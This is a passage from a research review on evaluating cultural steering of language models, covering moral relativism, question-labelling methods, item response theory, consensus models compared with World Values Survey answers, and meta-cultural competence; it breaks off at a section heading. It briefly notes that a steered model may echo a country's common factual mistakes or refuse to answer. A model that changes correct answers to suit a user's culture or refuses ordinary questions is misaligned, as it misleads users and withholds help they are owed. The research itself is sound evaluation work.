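But agreement is a poor foundation for rights, because if people had rights only when most of the world endorsed them, an unpopular group could lose its rights when it needed them most. A better defence appeals to what happens to people who lack this protection. That is a moral argument, and evaluators who adopt the limit should say so, as should developers who write such a limit into a model's rules. The argument is stronger for some rights than for others. Torture is much harder to defend as a local custom than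 tighter rules for newspapers are, so a dispute about newspapers needn't cast doubt on the ban on torture.

Judging a norm illegitimate doesn't determine what outsiders should do about it. Realists typically say that a society can be wrong even if others aren't entitled to interfere. Relativism doesn't guarantee tolerance, because "people ought to be tolerant" could be true in some societies and false in others.

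### Which norms vary, and which do people share?

Some moral rules are very widespread. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used records of 60 societies to test the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people will consider seven kinds of behaviour good wherever they arise: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. According to Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, the study drew on more than 600 sources, and Curry concluded that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code".

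Rules this general leave most disputes unresolved. People who all believe in helping their group may disagree about who belongs to it. The 90 townspeople could even say they were helping their group by keeping the well to themselves.

More specific norms vary, though perhaps less than expected. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a study led by Eriksson, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Societies with a more individualistic morality were generally more permissive, especially about vulgar behaviour, but less permissive about behaviour that people thought had bad consequences in a particular situation. Even so, Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) describes the similarities between societies as much greater than the differences.

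The researchers also compared their results with data from 20 years earlier and found that norms had become more permissive overall, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Barksdale explains in *We're Getting More Tolerant* that people may once have objected to vulgarity as degrading, but now object because it makes others uncomfortable. Two people can therefore give the same rating for different reasons, and a consensus model would count them as agreeing. This matters for legitimacy because only the second reason is about harm to other people.

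A norm is not a fact just because every society shares it. Curry argues that societies have common rules because people everywhere face similar social problems and solve them in similar ways. That could explain why people approve of deferring to superiors, whether or not their approval is justified. A servant with a cruel master, for example, has good reason to doubt that deference is right.

Wright explains how agreement about norms differs from agreement about physical facts. The ice on a pond explains why people believe that the pond is frozen, but it also explains why goldfish gather at the bottom, why someone slips, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. He argues that a moral obligation seems to affect the world only through people's awareness of it. Wright allows that this needn't trouble realists who ground morality in God's will or in natural facts. But they still need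 an argument for that view, and widespread agreement about a norm doesn't provide one.

### Which moral claims do people treat as objective?

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, ran three experiments on how far people regard their ethical beliefs as objective. They told participants that someone else in the study had denied a moral statement, and asked them what they made of the disagreement. Researchers who run studies of this kind usually count people as objectivists about a statement if they say only one side can be right. In effect, the researchers are asking the public to apply something like Wright's test.

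As the philosopher Beebe summarises the results, people treated ethical statements as more objective than conventions or tastes, and almost as objective as scientific claims. Their answers varied considerably, though, between people and between issues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are more likely to be objectivists about robbery than about abortion. They are also more likely to say that only one side of a disagreement can be right when both belong to the same culture.

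The wording and design of these studies affect their results. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, found high rates of objectivism about harmful acts after changing the design, for instance by varying whether the other party could understand the harmful action. Moss (2025), in *Signaling intolerance*, notes that researchers have used the same terms for different positions, which makes their findings hard to compare.

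Sorting questions by asking respondents which ones have an objective answer is risky. In later work, Goodwin and Darley found that people rated an ethical statement as more objective when they thought more people agreed with it. Such ratings would therefore partly repeat the pattern of agreement that the evaluator already has, and could make a popular prejudice look like a fact.

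## How else can questions be sorted by whether culture matters?

A consensus model needs answers from many people in every group and still can't distinguish a custom from a common mistake. Most people who build benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for testing language models, use other methods. Some ask people to label the questions, some write a definition of what counts as cultural, and some have language models play members of different cultures. Test designers also have a statistical check called differential item functioning.

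| Method | Who or what decides | Evidence | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus model | A statistical model | Agreement among respondents | Accepting a shared mistake |
| Human labels | Annotators | Their own reading of the question | Missing differences they have never met |
| Definition | The researchers who write it | Their account of what culture covers | Confusing a cultural topic with a varying answer |
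| Role-played cultures | Language models | Differences between simulated answers | Keeping famous differences and losing others |
| Differential item functioning | A statistical test | Scores of equally able people | Flagging questions with one correct answer |

### Human labels

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions from MMLU, a set of English multiple-choice exam questions that developers often translate to test models in other languages. For the study, 200 annotators labelled 2,850 questions, 50 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. At least three people read each question and marked whether a correct answer depended on knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. If at least half of a question's annotators marked the same kind of knowledge, the question counted as "culturally sensitive". The rest counted as "culturally agnostic".

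This gave 792 sensitive questions (28%) and 2,058 agnostic ones. More than half of the sensitive questions needed only geographic knowledge, and about a third needed only cultural knowledge. Of the culture tags, 86.5% were for Western culture. Annotators mostly agreed. Their labels were unanimous in anatomy and differed most in the subject Moral Scenarios.

These labels record what a person has to know to answer a question, not whether the answer varies by culture. The annotators' guidelines give the coloured powder used at Holi, the California Gold Rush and logical fallacies as examples of cultural or regional knowledge, but the facts about all three are the same for everyone. Even the Moral Scenarios questions specify "moral standards in the US", so they are descriptive questions about one country. An evaluator who expected a steered model to change its answers to the sensitive questions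 would often penalise it for answering correctly.

The agnostic questions are more useful, because steering should change almost none of their answers. An evaluator should still check them for facts that vary by place. For example, annotators labelled every question they saw on clinical knowledge as agnostic, although some medical guidance differs between countries.

It is also unclear how much the labels matter for comparing models. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all the labelled questions and then on each kind separately. On average, 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions alone, and 3.4 on the agnostic ones. But the agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them was bound to be closer to the overall ranking.

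### Is the cultural knowledge necessary?

A question can mention a place without requiring any knowledge of it, such as a maths problem about when a train from Paris will arrive. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) therefore told annotators to mark a kind of knowledge only if someone needs it to answer correctly. The study used 500 questions, 100 each in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish, mostly from local exams, citizenship tests and quizzes. Three native speakers labelled each question.

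The annotators also gave each question a separate sensitive or agnostic label, and they could call a question sensitive because of a cultural cue even if the answer didn't depend on it. The two labels conflicted on only 10 of the 500 questions. Separating questions that need a cultural cue from those that only mention one therefore made little difference here, though it might matter more for questions with place names that don't affect the answer.

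All three annotators agreed on the sensitive or agnostic label for between 65% of questions (Norwegian) and 91% (Estonian). The consensus model's reasoning gives a rough idea of how many majority labels are wrong. If each annotator is right with probability p and their errors are independent, all three agree with probability

p³ + (1 − p)³

An agreement rate of 65% implies that p is about .87, so the majority label is wrong on about 5% of questions. At 91%, p is about .97 and the majority is wrong on about 0.3%. These estimates leave out any mistakes the annotators share. If all three grew up where hosts open presents at once, they may not realise that the custom differs elsewhere. A consensus model could detect that difference if the evaluator surveyed the right countries.

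Annotators have a different advantage in that they can think about why an answer might vary. Someone who knows what a headquarters is can see that the IMF's location doesn't depend on who is asking, even if many Germans in a survey say it's in Geneva.

Like the eigenvalue ratio, agreement statistics for labels can mislead because they depend on the mix of questions. Fleiss' kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. The Danish annotators were unanimous on 84% of questions, but their kappa was only .25. They chose the "sensitive" label in 277 of 300 judgements, and two people choosing labels at random in those proportions would agree 86% of the time. Pairs of annotators actually agreed 89% of the time, only slightly more often than chance.

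Annotators found it harder to say which kind of knowledge a question required. They all agreed on 269 of the 500 questions and gave three different answers on 23. The line between regional and cultural knowledge is often unclear, but someone evaluating steering can usually ignore it, because they can't tell from either label whether the answer should change.

Language models can label far more questions than people can. Thellmann and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on this task, and it matched the human majority on 90.6% of the 500 questions. Most of its errors were agnostic questions that it labeled sensitive. On a held-out sample of questions from *Global MMLU*, it matched only 73.3% of the labels and missed 38% of the sensitive questions. During development, the model had often overlooked imperial units and terms from Western philosophy, such as "consequentialism". The human labels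 for the held-out sample were also less certain, because annotators had been unanimous about the knowledge required for only 36% of the 400 questions from which the researchers drew it.

### Definitions

In Google's framework, Dev and colleagues say that a model should itself be able to detect whether a request is "culturally laden", meaning that a good answer requires knowledge of a culture, or "culturally agnostic". They call this skill "cultural sensing". One proposed test pairs "How should I address a professor?" with "How do I calculate the area of a circle?"

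A universally true answer can still be about a culture, as with the rules of Bharatanatyam. Dev and colleagues add that apparently universal rules can vary in their details. Haiku have the same structure everywhere, but Japanese poets count morae (units of sound), while poets writing in English traditionally count syllables.

This is why the framework has a second step, "cultural scoping", in which the model determines whether a request is global or concerns a particular place or group. The two steps separate cases that the labels in *Global MMLU* combine. A question about how people celebrate Holi is culturally laden but has the same answer for every user, whereas the answer to "Is it polite to leave food on my plate?" depends on where the user is eating.

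A model could recognise that a question is agnostic and still change its answer to suit a culture. For example, it could correctly classify the location of the IMF as a universal fact but say Geneva when playing a German. The framework doesn't apply the rest of its cultural assessment to agnostic requests, so an evaluator who wants to detect over-adaptation should also compare the model's answers with and without a cultural cue.

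Definitions also rely on the knowledge of whoever applies them. According to Dev and colleagues, leaving food on the plate is polite in China because it signals abundance, while in the United States and Japan it may suggest waste or dislike. That may be right, but applying the definition can't confirm it. Researchers could use a consensus model to test whether Chinese diners agree with each other, and whether older and younger diners give the same answer.

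### Role-played cultures

Another approach is to ask language models to answer as members of different cultures and keep the questions on which the answers differ. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used such a filter in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* to build Re³Culture, a dataset of how people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore respond to everyday dilemmas.

The filter has four steps:

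- GPT-5.2 removes questions that facts or rules can settle, and keeps those where values or social norms determine the main judgement.
- The same model searches the web for evidence that people really face or discuss the situation.
- Models from several families answer from their default perspective and while playing members of different cultures. A question stays only if the answers reveal several defensible orderings of values, and if the answers for the target culture differ in substance from those for other cultures.
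- A final check keeps questions where a change in the priority given to recognised values, such as conformity or independence, could plausibly change the answer.

Participants from each country then choose among the remaining questions. They respond to a question only if they rate it at least 4 for its importance in their culture, its distinctiveness and its plausibility in real life.

The role-playing step measures differences between simulations, which may come from real variation, stereotypes or both. Yao and colleagues' results give reasons to suspect stereotypes. When they compared simulated answers with those of more than 700 people, the simulations varied too little within each country. The simulations were also generally closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what they valued themselves. The simulations fitted adults under 45 better than older people, and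 in Singapore they fitted the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

A filter with these biases will tend to keep differences that are already well known. Participants can reject a question that relies on a false stereotype, but they never see the questions that the models wrongly discarded. If older Koreans and older Japanese people disagree about a family duty but their simulated answers are the same, the filter removes the question before anyone from either country can review it. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by showing participants a random sample of the discarded questions.

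Human approval isn't a complete safeguard either. To rate a question as distinctive, participants have to judge how their culture differs from others, and they may know those mainly by reputation. Comparing the answers people give is a better test. When Yao and colleagues did this with a survey of basic values, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was .306, not much smaller than the .354 between cultures. A filter based only on differences between countries would miss much of this variation.

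Even a correct simulation may not show that the answer should change, because the filter also counts differences in justification. In one example from the dataset, participants from Singapore and China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean emphasised accuracy and the Chinese participant public order. A question like this can pass the filter even though the recommendation is the same for both countries, and a model that changed its recommendation between them would be over-adapting.

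Sorting questions by role-play is similar to using a consensus model in which all the respondents are simulated. It is practical for screening thousands of questions, but the simulated respondents, like other panels of language models, may make the same errors as one another.

### Separating language skill from local knowledge

Comparing a model's raw scores on culturally sensitive questions and on the rest can mislead, because one set may be easier. The models that Singh and colleagues tested did better on the culturally sensitive questions, probably because more of those came from the humanities and social sciences, where the models were stronger. On a smaller set with equal numbers of both kinds, the same models did worse on the sensitive questions.

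Item response theory addresses this by estimating how hard each question is along with how able each test-taker is. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Ability resembles competence in a consensus model, but the researcher must already know the answer key.

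*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) used the Rasch model to test whether language models access local knowledge better in the local language or in English. The study covered 79 models and 13 languages besides English. The culture-agnostic questions and their labels came from *Global MMLU*. The culture-specific questions came from local benchmarks, and native speakers confirmed that they required local knowledge. Each model answered both kinds in English and in the local language.

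The researchers then calculated three gaps:

- GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-agnostic questions
- LocalGap = the same difference, on culture-specific questions
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

For Telugu and Nepali, the average GlobalGap was −1.22 and the average LocalGap was −0.27. With these gaps, a model that answers 80% of questions of some fixed difficulty correctly in English would get 54% right in the local language if the questions were culture-agnostic and 75% if they were culture-specific. The KnowledgeGap is positive, at 0.95, because the model loses much less accuracy in the local language when the questions are about local culture.

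The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language that the researchers examined in detail. They conclude that local languages usually give models better access to local knowledge, but that weaker language skills hide this advantage. The GlobalGap matters to evaluators who steer a model by changing the language, because a model that gets a question about gold wrong in Telugu may be having trouble with Telugu rather than over-adapting.

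The size of the KnowledgeGap is less certain, because the method assumes that translation doesn't make a question harder. The agnostic questions were originally in English and the culture-specific ones in the local language. If translation in either direction lowers apparent ability by t, the GlobalGap falls by t and the LocalGap rises by t. The KnowledgeGap then rises by 2t even if the model has no better access to local knowledge. This follows from the formulas and is not a published finding. With t = 0.4, enough to reduce a score of 80% to 73%, translation alone would produce a KnowledgeGap of 0.8, about as large as the averages that Zhang and colleagues report.

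Translation probably doesn't explain everything. Native speakers found serious errors in at most 7% of the English translations for any language, and the researchers removed the flawed ones. The KnowledgeGap in Chinese was also 0.70 larger for models from China than for other models, which a translation problem affecting all models equally would not cause. But an accurate translation can be harder than the original, for instance when English has no common word for a local institution.

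### Differential item functioning

Psychometricians can check whether a question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF), which means that people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. In the Rasch model, a question with DIF has a different difficulty, b, for each group.

Suppose American and German students take a 30-question physics test, and one question gives distances in miles. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard test for DIF, compares students with the same total score, because one country's students may know more physics. Suppose 80% of the Americans and 60% of the Germans with a total score of 20 answered the question correctly. The odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 for the Americans and 1.5 to 1 for the Germans, an odds ratio of 2.7. The method combines these ratios across all the total scores. A combined ratio near 1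 indicates no DIF, and a ratio well above 1 suggests that the miles put the Germans at a disadvantage.

This test gives evaluators a separate result for each question, which the eigenvalue ratio can't do. It also takes differences in general ability into account. But it works only if the researcher has an answer key for scoring the answers. The question of whether to open a present at once has no answer that is correct for both Indonesians and Americans. If a researcher scored everyone against the American custom, Indonesians would appear to lack ability, and matching people by total score would make no sense.

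Psychometricians also use DIF with attitude surveys, where they match people on a trait such as individualism instead of on ability. They don't need correct answers for this, but they have to decide which answers indicate more of the trait and assume that the questions measure the same trait in both groups. Those assumptions are doubtful for a questionnaire that covers topics as unrelated as presents, headscarves and haemorrhage.

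DIF also requires anchor questions that are equally hard for both groups. If every question on the physics test were one unit harder for Germans, the results would be the same as if the test were fair and the Germans' ability were one unit lower, because the Rasch formula contains only the difference θ − b.

Unfair anchors can make fair questions look unfair. Suppose half the questions use miles and are one unit harder for Germans, while the other half are equally hard for everyone. If the researcher treats the whole test as the anchor, the Germans' ability will look about half a unit too low. The questions with miles will then seem half a unit too hard for Germans, and the fair questions will seem half a unit too easy. Researchers often remove the most suspicious questions from the anchor set and repeat the analysis, but this works reliably only when most questions are fair.

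An evaluator using DIF to find culture-independent questions therefore has to start with some already known to be equally hard for both groups. Human labels can suggest candidates, but a question with a culture-independent answer may still be harder for one group. In the survey replies to the IMF question, for example, the odds of a correct answer were nearly six times as high in the Philippines as in Germany. If Germans and Filipinos with the same general knowledge differed that much, the question would show strong DIF and make a poor anchor, although its correct answer is the same in both countries.

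## What have consensus models shown about language models?

Researchers have mostly used consensus models to compare language models with people, not to sort questions. In the most detailed comparison, Pothugunta and Lalor gave ten language models questions from the World Values Survey. They examined whether the models arrived at the same answer key as people in a given country, and whether the models agreed with each other as much as those people did.

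The human replies came from ten countries in wave 7 of the survey and covered 146 questions from 12 domains, such as corruption, religion and migration. The study calls Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands "single-culture" because they have little ethnic diversity, and it calls Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States "multi-culture". It bases these labels on the probability that two randomly chosen residents of a country belong to different ethnic groups, which ranges from .011 in Japan to .657 in Peru.

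The ten models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS, Phi-3, two versions of Llama and five of Qwen. Each answered under six prompts that named the country, giving 60 rows of answers per country. Four prompts were variations on "How would someone from Germany answer?", one asked for a "culturally appropriate answer", and one told the model it was a German citizen filling in a survey.

In their first analysis, Pothugunta and Lalor added these 60 rows to the table of human replies and estimated the competence of people and models together. People had the highest average competence in five domains, including happiness, migration and trust, but some models scored higher than people in other domains. The researchers warn that these higher scores don't show better cultural knowledge. A model that always gave a country's average answer would fit the key better than nearly all of that country's citizens, because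 hardly anyone is average on every question.

### Three patterns of agreement

The second analysis estimated separate answer keys for the people and the models, using the informal version of CCT for rating scales. It compared them with two measures. The first, which the paper calls "consensus consistency", is the share of questions on which the two keys match after rounding:

key match = questions with the same rounded answer / all questions

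The second compares how strongly each group agrees internally. The variance explained (VE) is the first eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, so it is close to 1 when a single pattern accounts for nearly all the agreement. The measure is

difference in variance = VE of the models − VE of the people

A positive number means the models agree with each other more strongly than the people do. The table gives the averages for each group of countries.

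| Domain | Key match, single-culture | Key match, multi-culture | Difference in variance, single-culture | Difference in variance, multi-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | .880 | .800 | +.121 | +.228 |
| Religious values | .800 | 1.000 | +.176 | +.167 |
| Migration | .650 | .250 | +.085 | +.121 |
| Social values and stereotypes | .630 | .608 | +.065 | +.042 |
| Trust and membership | .539 | .398 | −.011 | +.045 |
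| Ethical values | .495 | .337 | −.216 | −.101 |
| Political culture | .487 | .238 | +.040 | +.151 |
| Science and technology | .480 | .360 | +.150 | +.202 |
| Political participation | .405 | .490 | +.034 | +.071 |
| Security | .371 | .771 | −.071 | +.080 |
| Happiness and well-being | .360 | .440 | −.305 | −.031 |
| Economic values | .320 | .280 | +.082 | +.139 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly found the human key but agreed on it too strongly. Pothugunta and Lalor call this "consensus inflation". On happiness in the single-culture countries, they found a "consensus gap", in which the models agreed with each other much less than people did and the models' key matched the human one on only 36% of questions. On science and economics, they found a "heterogeneity gap", in which the models agreed strongly on a key that usually differed from the human one.

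The comparison between single-culture and multi-culture countries is less informative because each group had only five countries. After correcting for the number of domains tested, only the difference in variance for happiness was statistically significant. Even the large gap in key match on migration (.650 and .250) could be due to chance.

Larger models generally agreed more strongly, while the two weakest, Qwen 7B and Phi-3, often had the poorest fit, especially on happiness, ethical values and political culture. Some of the apparent lack of agreement may therefore come from combining strong and weak models in one sample.

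### Sixty rows are not sixty respondents

The 60 rows break the assumption of local independence. They come from ten models made by four companies, and every model appears six times. Even models from different companies learn from similar text and tend to share errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that, on questions with known answers, the errors of nine models had an average correlation of .39. By the formula for correlated voters given earlier, the nine models are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × .39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

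Language models also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of .77, compared with about .1 to .3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, which may help explain why larger models agreed more strongly in the survey study.

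Repeated rows can even make random answers look like consensus. Suppose a domain has five questions. Because correlation ignores each respondent's overall level, the answers can vary in only four independent ways, so the first factor must explain at least a quarter of the variance. Chance raises this share, especially in a small sample. By a rough calculation, the first factor would explain about .27 of the variance if 1,400 people answered at random, and about .32 if 60 did. If ten models answered at random but each repeated its answers under all six prompts, the figure would be about .42. The difference between the models and the 1,400 people would then be +.15, although neither group had any consensus. Real replies aren't random, so this doesn't explain the results away, but many of the differences in the table are no larger than .15.

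The models and the people also had different tasks. Interviewers asked people for their own opinions, while most prompts asked models to predict how someone from the country would answer. Sixty Germans describing a typical German would probably agree with each other more than 60 Germans giving their own opinions. To find out whether models exaggerate consensus, researchers would have to compare the models' predictions with people's predictions.

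Agreement among simulated citizens doesn't show that they represent their country. The panels of four personas in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* easily passed the eigenvalue test for consensus. The researchers then gave each panel the profile of a different country, chosen at random. On one model, the average distance from the target country's human preferences barely changed, from .356 to .357. On a larger model, it rose from .395 to .412. The correct profile gave better results in only 11 of the 20 countries on the first model and 12 on the second.

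The steering method also affects how strongly simulated populations differ. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), one prompting method exaggerated the differences between countries in 33 of 36 country-model combinations, while another understated them in 33 of 36. Pothugunta and Lalor found that their results depended more on the domain than on the prompt, but their six prompts were all short and fairly similar. Longer personas or steering vectors might produce different patterns.

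### How the questions affect the scores

Mixed response scales can also create false agreement. If one question uses a scale from 1 to 4 and another a scale from 1 to 10, most people will give a higher number on the second. Their answers will then correlate even if they share no opinions. The World Values Survey mixes scales within several domains. Its happiness section, for example, measures life satisfaction from 1 to 10 and health from 1 to 5.

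Judging by their published scores, Pothugunta and Lalor seem to have mostly avoided this problem by analysing blocks of questions that share a scale. A key match averaged over five countries must equal a whole number of matches divided by five times the number of questions. The scores for ethical values are 32/95 and 47/95, which fit the 19 questions that ask whether an act is justifiable but not the full section of 23. The corruption scores fit a block of five questions but not the full section of nine.

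Domains are still hard to compare because their scales differ in length, and rounding makes a match less likely on a longer scale. Averages of 6.4 and 6.6 on a ten-point scale round to 6 and 7, which counts as a mismatch. Averages of 1.6 and 2.4 on a four-point scale are further apart, but both round to 2 and count as a match. The blocks on science, economics and ethical values all use ten-point scales, and none of their key matches reaches .5. Models may well have the wrong key on science, but comparing it with corruption, which uses a four-point scale, exaggerates the difference.

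The perfect match on religion is less impressive than it looks. The only block in that section with at least four questions asks whether people believe in God, life after death, hell and heaven. A model that said "yes" to all four would match the human key in any country where most people believe in all of them. Also, if someone gives the same answer to every question, their answers can't be correlated with anyone else's because they don't vary. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that the method can't meaningfully compare people's competence when replies are this uniform.

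The questions labelled "happiness" ask how often the respondent's family has gone without enough food, medicine, a cash income or safe shelter, or has felt unsafe from crime at home. They are about hardship, and the answers depend on each family's circumstances, so there is no cultural answer to know. A German family that has gone hungry isn't less competent in German culture. Where most families answer "never", strong agreement reflects living standards, and the difference of −.305 doesn't show that models misunderstand a shared idea of happiness.

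### The survey's knowledge questions

A few of the survey's questions could help test whether consensus models separate facts from values. Besides asking where the IMF is based, interviewers asked which of France, China and India has no permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council (India) and which problem Amnesty International deals with (human rights). Comparing models' answers to these questions with their answers to opinion questions would show whether models steered toward a country keep the correct answers or copy that country's common mistakes.

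Pothugunta and Lalor almost certainly left these questions out, because they excluded groups of fewer than four questions and there are only three knowledge questions. Their numbering also suggests this, since they list questions about membership of organisations as the third block on social capital. The earlier groups with enough questions to include cover trust in people and confidence in institutions, which leaves no block for the knowledge questions that come just before membership.

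They also removed respondents with missing values, which would have caused another difficulty because the survey codes "don't know" as missing. According to IHSN, 47.1% of the 1,400 respondents in Peru said they didn't know which country lacked a permanent seat, 27.1% correctly chose India and 17.7% chose China. Leaving out everyone who didn't name a country would raise the share of correct answers to 53%. Removing "don't know" replies thus makes a group look better informed than it is and discards evidence that the question is hard.

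Three questions are too few to estimate an answer key. A direct test would need the same people and steered models to answer perhaps 30 factual questions, in line with Gatewood's advice on questionnaire length, and a similar number about values. The study shows how models' opinions compare with people's, but not whether CCT can distinguish factual questions, such as one about gold, from questions about values, such as one about headscarves.

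### Do models know which matters vary?

A model may have learned many facts about particular cultures without having learned which facts vary between cultures. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, call awareness of this variation "variational awareness" and argue that it matters more, because no developer can train a model on every culture it will encounter. A model with this awareness should recognise when an answer depends on culture, even if it hasn't learned the answer for the user's culture. It could then respond with a question to the user instead of a guess.

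Their main example is which side of the road people drive on. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right and one-third on the left, but each country has a fixed rule. A model should therefore be uncertain when the question names no country and much more certain when it does. Saha and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each answer. With probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, H is .92. With one certain answer, it is 0. They then calculate

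Δ = H without a country − H with a country

and average this over countries. For driving, Δ should be positive. For the chemical symbol for gold, it should be about 0, because the model should be equally certain whether or not the question mentions Kenya.

Saha and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B with 25 questions for each of China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. The model answered 44% of questions correctly for each of China, India and Iran, but naming the country made it more certain on 40% of questions for China, 48% for India and only 24% for Iran. Average certainty increased only for the United States. Accuracy and awareness therefore seem partly separate, although India and Iran differ by only six questions.

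Δ measures certainty, not correctness. Suppose naming Kenya makes a model 95% sure that people there drive on the left, which is correct. H falls from .92 to .29. It would fall by the same amount if the model became 95% sure that they drive on the right. Δ also would not detect the error if a model was certain that the IMF is in Washington but became equally certain that it is in Geneva when the prompt mentioned Germany.

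*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the idea to whole domains. The researchers tested eight models on nine domains, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) explains the method, which draws on CCT and in effect treats each country, as the model portrays it, as a respondent. The researchers ask a model the same question about each of 170 countries, record the probability it gives to every possible answer, and calculate how similar these sets of probabilities are for each pair of countries.

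Two numbers summarise the resulting table. *Effective rank* measures how many distinct patterns it contains. The usual definition is

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of the total. Four equally important patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. The second number, the *spectral gap ratio*, is high when countries have similar answers and low when they differ. Together, they divide domains into four types.

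| Number of patterns | Similarity between countries | Expected structure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | High | Nearly everyone is alike | House numbers |
| Many | Low | Each country is different | Currency |
| Many | High | Widely shared answers with local variations | Food |
| Few | Low | Several separate blocs | Religion |

All eight models placed food beside currency, as if each country's cuisine were unique to it. The researchers conclude that models learn national dishes as separate, stereotyped labels and miss the ingredients and cooking styles that neighbouring countries share. Models may still represent some regional similarity internally, since Arif and colleagues found that three models represented countries in the same region 19% to 28% closer together than countries in different regions.

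The researchers also asked 80 people from 16 world regions to rank the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. MBZUAI describes these rankings as the standard for scoring the models, but they provide little support for the conclusion about food. Participants placed national dishes near the country-specific end, close to currency, much as the models did. The claim that the models are wrong therefore depends on the researchers' account of how cuisines are related. The rankings also can't show whether answers in a domain differ in every country or are similar within clusters of countries.

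MBZUAI reports that all eight models put food in the high-variation group, but also that GPT-2, a much older model, treated every domain as the same everywhere. These statements contradict each other if GPT-2 was one of the eight.

Newer models trained to follow instructions came closer to the human rankings than older ones, but larger models weren't consistently better. For example, Llama's 8-billion-parameter version did better than its 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers tested no large closed models and asked everything in English, so the results may not apply to the best current systems.

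They also checked whether the measure predicted how well a model could help people from unfamiliar cultures. Six models recommended recipes in 1,200 conversations with users that GPT-4o simulated from the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. The Llama models, which had done well on the structural measure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes than the Gemma models. Seven volunteers who rated a sample of the conversations ranked the models in a similar order to the automated judge, although they found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

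This method comes closer than survey matching to testing whether a model can identify which answers should change. But it classifies whole domains, so it has the same weakness as sorting questions by topic. It also measures the model's predictions about variation, so if a model wrongly predicts that the correct answer to a question about the IMF is different for Germans, that question will look cultural.

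### Common sense as agreement

Researchers have also replaced a fixed answer key with human agreement when testing common sense. *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used 4,407 statements rated by 2,046 people. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers asked 34 language models the same two questions.

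They scored each model on how often it agreed with the human majority (consensus) and how often it correctly predicted the majority's view (awareness). The final score is

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Asking a model both whether it agrees with a statement and whether most people would agree helps to distinguish disagreeing with a common view from not knowing that the view is common. For example, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Claude 3 Opus disagreed, but it correctly predicted that most people would agree. Its disagreement lowered its consensus score, and its correct prediction raised its awareness score.

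The models averaged 71.9%, and 24 of the 34 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and did better than 64.5% of people. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rankings are weak evidence about current ones. As with the survey-matching score, a model loses points for correcting a popular mistake.

The researchers then treated each model as a simulated population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 90%, they counted this as 90% of its population agreeing. They scored every statement by how close the population came to a unanimous answer and how well its members predicted that answer. The best model's scores correlated at .43 with the human scores, compared with .60 between two random halves of the human sample. GPT-4o's correlation was .13. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which made their simulated populations nearly unanimous on statements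 that divided real people.

In the human ratings, agreement separates facts from opinions on average, but not reliably for a single statement. Statements that raters classified as facts, such as "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church", scored an average of 9.38 points higher than opinions, a difference that is clear over thousands of statements. But with about 23 raters per statement, the standard error for a statement that 80% of people agree with is about 8 percentage points, and the consensus part of the score doubles it to about 17.

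Most of the raters lived in the United States, so their agreement can't distinguish a fact known everywhere from an American custom.

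## Does cultural steering change answers that should stay the same?

Researchers can look for over-adaptation by asking a model questions with fixed answers, steering it toward a culture and asking again. Several studies have done roughly this, and accuracy often falls. The model may have adopted a mistake that is common in the target country, which would be over-adaptation. But steering can also damage a model's abilities in general or make it refuse to answer, and an accuracy score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

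### Steering toward a country's values

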